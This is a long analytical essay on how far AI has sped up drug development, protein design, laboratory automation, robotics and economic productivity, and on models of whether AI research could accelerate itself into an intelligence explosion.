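Choosing better drug candidates may matter more than finding them faster. Instant discovery would bring each new drug forward by eight years, but companies would still get only six successes a year unless they paid for more trials. Doubling the pass rates in phases 2 and 3 would give patients four times as many new drugs. It would also double the number of phase 3 trials, because more drugs would get that far, but each success would take half as many phase 3 trials as before.

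There is little sign of this improvement yet. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, though the advantage might not last into later testing. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe, which is partly a problem of chemistry. Many drugs fail in phase 2 because researchers misunderstood the disease. VRG50635, a drug candidate for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified using AI, never got past an early trial.

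### The test of a new target

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, will be a harder test of AI than zasocitinib. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says AI both identified the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

In a 12-week phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging because existing drugs only slow the disease. But the trial was short and split its few patients among different doses and a placebo, so one or two unusual patients could have noticeably changed a group's average. The investigators called for larger and longer trials, according to AJMC.

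Phase 3 began in China in September 2026, with about 320 patients planned at 47 centres. Each will take the drug or a placebo for a year. The main results are due around October 2029, about 37 months after the trial began, and finding patients presumably takes up much of the remaining time.

Recruitment takes even longer for GB-0895, an asthma drug that its maker, Generate Biomedicines, says it optimised with AI. The first patient in its phase 3 trials received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling 1,572 people in the first half of 2028. Recruitment would therefore take about two years of a roughly three-year programme. Reasoning cannot shorten a year of treatment, but more clinics, simpler rules or a better way of finding eligible patients could shorten recruitment.

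A more effective drug would still need large trials. About 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo. With just 20 patients in each group, those rates would give about 14 successes against two, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in 1,000 trials. Takeda nevertheless collected results from nearly 3,000 patients. One good reason to do so is to detect rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 20 people has a 2% chance of including such a case, while one that gives it to 3,000 has a 95% chance. To do without the larger trial, regulators would need an AI that could predict rare harms, and good evidence that its predictions were right.

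### Proteins designed in two days

AI has made more measurable progress in the laboratory. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which two Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a target protein, as many drugs do. With no scientific guidance after the first prompt, the models chose where the minibinders should attach, ran existing protein-design programs and picked the most promising designs. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins.

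Of the models' 1,320 designs, 354 stuck to their targets, and the models succeeded with 14 of the 15 targets. When Claude Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, 35% of its designs worked, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. At that rate, a laboratory has to test about three designs on average to find one that works, instead of seven to ten.

This comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the typical projects had different targets. On RBX1, a protein that many people had designed binders for in a competition, Mythos Preview's success rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for the entrants. Anthropic was also testing its own product, though it published the designs and the laboratory data.

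The results varied in ways nobody had predicted. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein clearly worked. Claude Opus 4.8 designed binders for TNFα, the target of the drug Humira, while Mythos Preview, the more capable model overall, failed to. Anthropic doesn't know why. The models would not have submitted the failed designs if they could have identified them beforehand, so laboratory tests were still needed to find out which designs worked.

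The design sessions took a day or two, but the laboratory work takes weeks. If a specialist needs six weeks to design proteins and a laboratory needs four weeks to test them, cutting the design time to two days shortens the project from ten weeks to just over four. Fewer failed designs would save money but might not save any more time, because a laboratory can test eight designs in parallel as quickly as three. Fewer failures do save time when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

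Anthropic says that binding is only the first step towards a drug and that minibinders are not a standard kind of drug. It also accepts that many obstacles to faster drug development are matters of policy and operations, not science.

In the same report, Claude Opus 5 analysed a chemical sample from a laboratory's raw data. It found a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The slower of its two analyses took 23 minutes. The laboratory's staff spend only about two minutes of hands-on work on that kind of analysis, but their finished report came four days after the first measurement because the work had to wait in a queue. So AI can speed up research even when it works more slowly than an expert, because it can start immediately. However, this was a single routine sample, and Claude had to correct one of its own conclusions.

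### An enzyme with no known job

Some discoveries need no new experiment at first, because the evidence is already in a database. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses. The system occurs beside repeated DNA sequences, as CRISPR does (Anthropic, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that an agent noticed the repeats by inspecting the sequence.

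In less than a day, the agents worked for a total of about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Yet in early October nobody knew what the system did. To find out, biologists will probably have to make the enzymes, put them in cells and see what changes. CRISPR was in the literature for decades before anyone used it to edit genes, and most odd patterns in DNA never become useful tools.

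Critics also dispute how much the agents discovered by themselves, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said their discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

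If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search is weaker evidence that AI can choose what to look for, but it still shows how fast AI can search data that people have already collected. Either way, the search took 21 hours, and the enzymes' function was still unknown weeks later.

### Laboratories without hands

Laboratory scientists spend much of their time moving small amounts of liquid from one tube to another. Adaptyv, one of the companies that tested Claude's proteins, has built machines to do this. A person or an AI agent sends the company a protein's sequence over the internet. Adaptyv's system converts the sequence into DNA with the instructions for making the protein, and automated equipment runs the tests. Adaptyv says this is many times faster and cheaper than having scientists do it by hand.

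In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory, read the results and designed the next round. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply outside living cells. After six rounds and about 36,000 different mixtures, the cost had fallen by 40%. The model needed all these trials to improve the recipe, and only a machine could have run so many so quickly.

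Automation can't speed up the living things in an experiment. If a human cell divides once a day, growing one cell into a million takes about 20 days. A robot can look after 10,000 dishes at once, but each will still take 20 days.

Robin, an AI system from the research organisation FutureHouse, shows how reasoning can save some of these steps. In 2025 it read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested treating it by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. People tested its proposed drugs on cells. Robin analysed the results and suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, which worked well in the next test. Doctors in Japan already use ripasudil for another eye disease, so researchers know a good deal about its safety. But these tests used cells in a dish, and only a trial in patients can show whether the drug protects sight.

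Kording takes the need for such trials as evidence that experiments will remain the limit on progress, because the supply of volunteers for medical research grows slowly. The protein results support the more optimistic view that intelligence lets researchers learn more from each experiment. Both views can be right about different stages of drug development. AI has already reduced the number of laboratory tests needed to find a protein that binds. Nobody has yet shown that it reduces the number of late-stage trials needed to find a drug that works, and those trials take the most time and money.

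### What holds robots back

Outside the laboratory, AI needs machines that can work in less orderly places. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that controls robots. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success.

Even a 4% failure rate adds up in a factory, where a robot repeats each task many times. If a car needs 50 parts and the robot has a 96% chance of installing each one correctly, it will get all 50 right in only 13% of cars. If it notices every failure and can try once more, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 92%. Recovering from mistakes may therefore matter as much as avoiding them.

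That month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. A simulated robot never has a flat battery or a worn gear, so most of the 39 failures probably came from how the model controlled it. This supports the argument by one of Kording's readers that robots mainly lack intelligence, not hardware.

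A good way to tell whether hardware or software limits a robot is to have a person operate it. If a skilled operator can do a job through the robot's cameras and arms, the hardware is good enough and the software is what limits the robot. In 2024 researchers at Stanford built Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels, for about $32,000, and an operator could use it to cook a meal. So better software could make existing robots much more useful. But operators are often slow and clumsy when using a robot, partly because they can't feel what it touches. Many humanoids also run for only a few hours before they need charging. Better software alone won't fix either problem, although AI might help engineers design better hands and batteries.

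### How fast robots could multiply

Even perfect robot software would need robots to run on. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. About 4.7 million were in use, and that number was growing by about 9% a year. Most are arms that repeat a few movements in one place.

Car factories suggest how much room there is for faster growth. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year. If a car weighs 1.5 tonnes and a humanoid 70 kilograms, 5% of that output by weight would equal about 96 million humanoids a year. This estimate covers materials and factory space, and is little guide to how quickly companies could make the motors, gears, sensors and chips. Some of those parts depend on the kind of unwritten know-how that Zeiss and China's rare-earth refiners took decades to build.

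The fastest estimates assume that robots build more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Before that, they think, AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years by telling human workers what to do. Small differences in the doubling time have enormous effects:

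| Time for the number of robots to double | Robots after ten years, starting from 4.7 million |
|---|---|
| 8 years, the rate in 2024 | 11 million |
| 2 years | 150 million |
| 1 year | 4.8 billion |

Nobody has built a factory that copies itself, so the one-year figure is a calculation of what might be possible. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their forecasts, though they say AI's means of acting on the world will matter greatly. A factory also needs mines, power stations and suppliers, and the slowest of these to grow would limit how fast factories could multiply, unless robots could expand it too.

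## How much AI has changed the economy and society so far

In July 2026 Smith wrote on Noahpinion that most people still drove to work, sat in front of a computer and collected a paycheck, although machines had become cleverer than people. American long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than it had ten years earlier. Smith also quotes Teslo's account of meeting a man at a conference who would have expected much higher economic growth if he had known a few years ago what AI would be able to do. Official statistics mostly support these impressions. The American economy is growing well, partly because companies are spending so much on AI, but there is little sign yet that using AI has made the economy as a whole more productive.

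### Growth and jobs

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Productivity, or output per hour of work, grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. That figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December.

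A single quarter is a poor guide, because the figures swing a lot. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had also first estimated the latest productivity growth at 3.6%. Longer periods are more informative:

| Period | Productivity growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
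| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but only about as fast as its average since the 1940s. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, code and images. They think AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They did most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

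AI has also clearly raised growth through investment, because a new data centre counts as output even if nobody uses it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI-related investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes (2026).

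Much of the equipment comes from abroad, though. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre and $600 million of that goes on imported chips, American output rises by only $400 million. The spending also reflects what investors expect from AI rather than what people have achieved with it.

AI's effect on jobs is also hard to find. Employment grew by about half a percent in the year to October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*. Employers then cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people. One economist quoted there called the report "shockingly weak", while another thought the country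 was running out of people to hire. Both could be right without AI taking jobs. Carollo and colleagues do find evidence of some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

### How much people use AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup found in November that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's August survey, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. That is higher than the Census Bureau's figure for businesses using AI at all, so the two must have surveyed different kinds of company.

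A rough calculation suggests that this much use would have only a small effect on the economy. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI daily each save half an hour in an eight-hour day and spend it on equally useful work. They would get about 6% more done, which would raise total output by about 1%. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Nobody could reliably detect this in the national figures, because revisions to them can be larger. The first estimate of the past year's productivity growth, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points below the latest one.

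Kapoor and Narayanan use a similar, earlier estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, productivity across the economy rises by about 0.1–0.9%.

### What electricity did for factories

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David examined this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and the spread of electric motors accounted statistically for about half the difference. The large gains therefore came about 40 years after the power station opened.

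In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand close to a shaft, regardless of the order of the work. Factories that replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept that layout. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could put up single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

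But this usually meant a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon one that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until large power companies spread, and engineers needed time to learn how to design the new plants.

AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, because people can use it on computers and internet connections they already have. More than half of American employees were using it at least occasionally within four years of ChatGPT's launch, while electric motors took nearly four decades to supply half of factory power. This comparison overstates AI's progress, since asking a chatbot for help a few times a year is a much smaller change than running a factory on electricity. The 16% of employees who use AI daily are a better comparison, though even their use may not have changed how their employers work.

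Even with AI, reorganising a company may take nearly as long as it ever did. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at Harvard in September 2026 that large companies often keep their data in separate places, and that AI may make little difference until they pay to reorganise that data. Zhao reported the conversation for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Such work can make productivity fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. Suppose five of a company's 100 employees spend a year sorting out its data. The company sells about 5% less that year for the same hours of work, so its measured productivity falls. If AI then lets everyone do 10% more, the investment pays off within a few years, but the first year's figures make AI look harmful.

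McCrory estimates that today's models, used as people already use them, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if the gains spread through the economy over a decade. His company sells AI, and he bases the estimate on the tasks its customers use it for, which probably suit AI unusually well. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, replied that work nobody has automated could limit the overall gain.

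AI also improves much faster than electric motors did. McCrory said that the range of tasks models can do alone doubles every four to seven months. This pace could shorten the delay, because a better model may do some of the reorganising itself. It could also lengthen the delay if companies put off rebuilding their systems around a model that will soon be out of date.

### Where little stands in the way

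Hackers don't need a regulator's approval or a new building, and they usually lose little when an attack fails. If obstacles like these explain why AI has changed so little, AI should have affected hacking quickly.

Cyberattacks rose sharply in autumn 2026. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones.

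The Japanese figures don't show how many of the breaches involved AI, though many people think a lot did. A single flaw in widely used software can also lead to hundreds of reports at once. But the British agency independently noticed the same trend, so AI probably caused at least part of the rise.

The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it saw. Attackers seem to have gained more from cheap, round-the-clock labour than from better ideas. But they had had access to language models for years before this rise, so the rise may have depended on the models first reaching a certain level of ability.

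Among lawful businesses, those that mainly handle information face relatively few physical obstacles. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. AI may not be the only cause. The sector is too small to change the national figures much. If an industry that makes up a twentieth of the economy becomes 10% more productive, productivity across the whole economy rises by only half a percent.

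### Three explanations for slow change

One explanation is that extra intelligence brings little benefit, as Chollet and Sosin suggest. McKinsey's survey gives this some support, since models improved enormously while the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed the same. But businesses that gained nothing from the best models would probably switch to cheaper ones. Carollo and colleagues cite spending data in which fewer than 6% of businesses use platforms associated with open models, which are usually cheaper. Habit and security worries could also explain the low share, so it is only weak evidence that firms value the extra ability.

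Teslo's explanation is that other inputs are holding AI back. Radiology is an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Kapoor and Narayanan note that forecasters instead expect the profession to grow for decades, apparently not because anyone has found a skill at which radiologists beat AI. The explanation also fits hacking and information businesses, which faced fewer obstacles and changed sooner.

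Rising prices can show which inputs are scarce. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other data centre inputs have risen in price enough to raise overall inflation. These shortages mainly limit how quickly companies can build AI, and they don't explain what prevents a hospital or a builder from benefiting from the AI that already exists.

It may also be too early for AI to have had a large effect, which is the simplest explanation given the adoption figures. If only 16% of employees use a tool daily, its effect on the economy will be small even if it helps them a great deal. But people adopt very useful tools quickly when they can, so low use may mean that AI isn't yet very useful to most people, or that something else is stopping them from using it.

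All three could be partly true. Many economists seem to think that events outside the laboratory matter most. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company employees and others, found that the median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only about 2.5% a year. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the survey's finding that disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts. The survey ended in February 2026, before that year's largest mathematical results.

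### A low ceiling or a delay

Economists can estimate AI's effect on productivity by multiplying four numbers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known forecasts that do this:

| | Daron Acemoglu | Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
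| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The second forecast is ten times the first, although no single number in it is more than three times as large.

The three explanations place the problem in different rows of the table. If more intelligence adds little, the cost saving is small and will stay small. If other inputs limit what AI can do, AI can affect few tasks, or using it is seldom profitable. If it is too early to see the effects, all these numbers may be large, but companies have so far used AI in only a few of the tasks where it would be profitable.

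National productivity statistics can't distinguish a small gain across much of the economy from a large gain in a small part of it. Suppose AI has raised productivity by 1% so far. It could have made a quarter of the economy 4% more productive, or a fortieth of it 40% more productive. If AI then spread to the whole economy with the same effect, the eventual gain would be 4% in the first case and 40% in the second.

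Results from companies that have finished reorganising around AI would be better evidence, because those companies' gains don't depend on how many others have done the same. Even these results could mislead us, since the first companies to reorganise are probably those with the most to gain. The results would also reflect the models available at the time, so they wouldn't show what later models might add.

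The explanations do make different predictions for the years to 2030:

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence buys little | Daily use becomes common, but productivity growth stays near 2%, and firms with the newest models do no better than firms with older ones | Better models keep producing large new gains at firms that had already reorganised |
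| Other inputs bind | Information businesses pull further ahead, while hospitals and builders gain little except where rules change or equipment becomes more plentiful | Large gains in hospitals and building without such changes |
| It is too early | Daily use rises well above 16%, more than 37% of companies report an effect on profit, and productivity growth then rises in most industries | Daily use becomes common and firms reorganise, but productivity growth doesn't rise |

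Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, offer some numbers to compare with events. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives their three scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | Share of tasks that use AI | Output compared with an economy without AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
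| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Little change |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

The extreme scenario would be obvious, but the modest one would be hard to detect because nobody can observe how the economy would have done without AI. The modest scenario would also fit all three explanations. In 2030, ChatGPT will be only about eight years old, and electricity had barely entered factories eight years after Edison's power station opened. Weak productivity growth in 2030 would therefore be good evidence of a low ceiling only if most companies had rebuilt their work around AI by then.

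## Whether AI can keep raising its own intelligence

An obstacle that stops today's AI might not stop an AI that today's AI helps to design. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion rests on this possibility. A machine that was better than people at designing machines could build a better machine, which could then build one even better.

The argument also has to assume that the gains don't shrink too fast. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale and designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, and each later gain is also half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120.

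### Reasons to expect shrinking gains

The computer scientist Ed Felten made this objection in a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, a vastly cleverer designer will improve its successors only a little faster. In Felten's model, the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so raising intelligence from 10 units to 1,000 would only triple the speed.

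Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 40 points a year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. An intelligence explosion depends on how much a better AI speeds up the next round of research, and we can't learn that from either the rating or the odds, although Felten calls Elo the natural measure.

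In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet used science as an example of a system that already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better instruments and computers. Yet he judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the 50 years before, despite exponential growth in the number of scientists. He said much the same of mathematics, though few people would say so in 2026. The comparison is still a fair warning that self-improvement may not speed up progress. However, science has improved scientists' tools but not their brains, whereas AI research could improve the researchers too.

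In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) objects mainly to how much growth an intelligence explosion requires. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such models to a 1960 paper that extended the trend in world population and projected an infinite population in 2026. The trend had fitted past growth well, but the population is now about eight billion.

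Thorstad expects AI research to slow down because good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AI systems doing the research could remember far more than people can, which Thorstad accepts would help, but the remaining problems would be just as hard.

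### When research feeds on itself

Economists have a model that makes this dispute more precise. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given computer, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then A improves at the speed

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

The number λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, but it is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

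growth rate = R^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. But suppose AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in step with A. If we set R equal to A, the formula becomes

growth rate = A^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is less than β. Both cases in the next table start at A = 1, with a growth rate of 100% a year.

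| Rise in software quality | Time if λ = 1 and β = 0.5 | Time if λ = 0.5 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 12 months | 2 years |
| 4 to 16 | 6 months | 4 years |
| 16 to 64 | 3 months | 8 years |
| 64 to 256 | 6 weeks | 16 years |

In the first case, each fourfold gain takes half as long as the last, so the gains take two years in total, and A grows past every finite number by then. In the second case, software keeps improving forever, but each fourfold gain takes twice as long as the last.

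Ord notes that this is a model of an "efficiency explosion", because A measures efficiency. Raising A tenfold gives a company ten times as many AI researchers but doesn't make them more intelligent. Ord treats the model as a rough lower bound, since the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### How much harder ideas get

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. Thorstad cites its finding that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years only because companies put far more labour and money into research.

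Even so, an explosion is possible in the model. Growth stayed steady, so R^λ must have risen by the same factor as A^β. Research effort rose about 18-fold, while 43 years of doubling every two years made chips about three million times better. Setting 18^λ equal to 3,000,000^β gives a β of about 0.19 times λ. Ideas did get harder to find, but so slowly relative to the improvement in chips that progress would have accelerated if better chips had supplied all the research effort themselves.

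Chip research also needs factories, which chips can't supply, and other fields seem much worse. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the American economy as a whole when λ is 1. At those values, self-driven growth would slow down quickly.

Researchers estimate the balance for AI software in the same way, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The result is λ/β, often called r, and an r above 1 means acceleration. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms have become three to six times as efficient each year. The higher figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put many tests on a single scale to compare models from different years. If research inputs grew fourfold a year, a threefold gain in efficiency would make r about 0.8, and a sixfold gain would make it about 1.3. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden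 put r at about 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Some of the measured gain may really come from extra chips, because certain improvements work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A new model might seem to need 3.3 times less computing than last year's methods would, but the reduction would have been only 2.5 times if the company had kept its training runs the same size. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, but the one in this example would lower r by about a quarter. That is enough to reduce r from 1.2 to 0.9, in which case progress would slow down instead of leading to an intelligence explosion.

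### The supply of experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing for experiments^0.45

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, as in the accelerating case above, but the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. AI labour still rises with A, so the growth rate becomes A^0.55 / A^0.5, or A^0.05. A fourfold improvement in software now raises the growth rate by only 7%, instead of doubling it. If β were 0.6, growth would slow as software improved.

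In this formula, labour can still partly replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5, even unlimited AI labour could at most double research effort. Growth would then slow for any β above zero.

The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a new method can train the same model with a quarter of the computing, the same chips can run four times as many tests, and progress may accelerate as in the original case. This reply works as long as small experiments predict the results of large ones. It is weaker for the improvements Davidson describes, whose benefits appear mainly in large training runs.

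Evidence from companies gives some support to each side. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in models' capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates were typically too high. AI can evidently improve a great deal without much larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a fixed supply of chips could still slow the discovery of better algorithms.

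### How short a cycle can get

Ord thinks truly runaway growth is harder than the equations imply, even if λ is greater than β and chips are plentiful. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can help. Ord compares this to the screech of a microphone near a loudspeaker, which grows in steps because the sound has to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone each time.

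Ord calls the length of one round of self-improvement the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite in that time, however large the gains are. Runaway growth therefore requires the rounds to get shorter without limit.

Ord illustrates the difference with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed reaches infinity after four years. Now suppose no doubling can take less than a month. After four years, computers would be only 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later, they would be about 260,000 times as fast.

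So a minimum generation time rules out infinity but still allows very fast growth. Ord expects AI's growth rate to rise while machines take over research from people, settle at a high level, and fall as AI approaches some ceiling. That ceiling could come from several places:

- Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn some things, and can't win every lopsided game or predict every chaotic system.
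- A mind that uses all the energy of one star has less to work with than one that uses a galaxy's.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far less capable than some other kind of program on the same hardware.
- The available data may contain too little information to teach many skills.
- Flaws in the AI that starts the process may stop it before any of these limits matter.

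Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and we couldn't tell from the early data where each would end. In Ord's example, an AI's monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30%. It would be growing faster than any exponential, but even if the pattern continued, it would never reach infinity. AI could also cause trouble without runaway growth. If it made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

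### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026. Engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in their productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI had raised their output fourfold.

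Claude is best at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. People still choose most of the goals. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of 129 cases, but Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went off course.

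METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much faster the company's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many tests, the models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

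The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests also have clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

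If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as software, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
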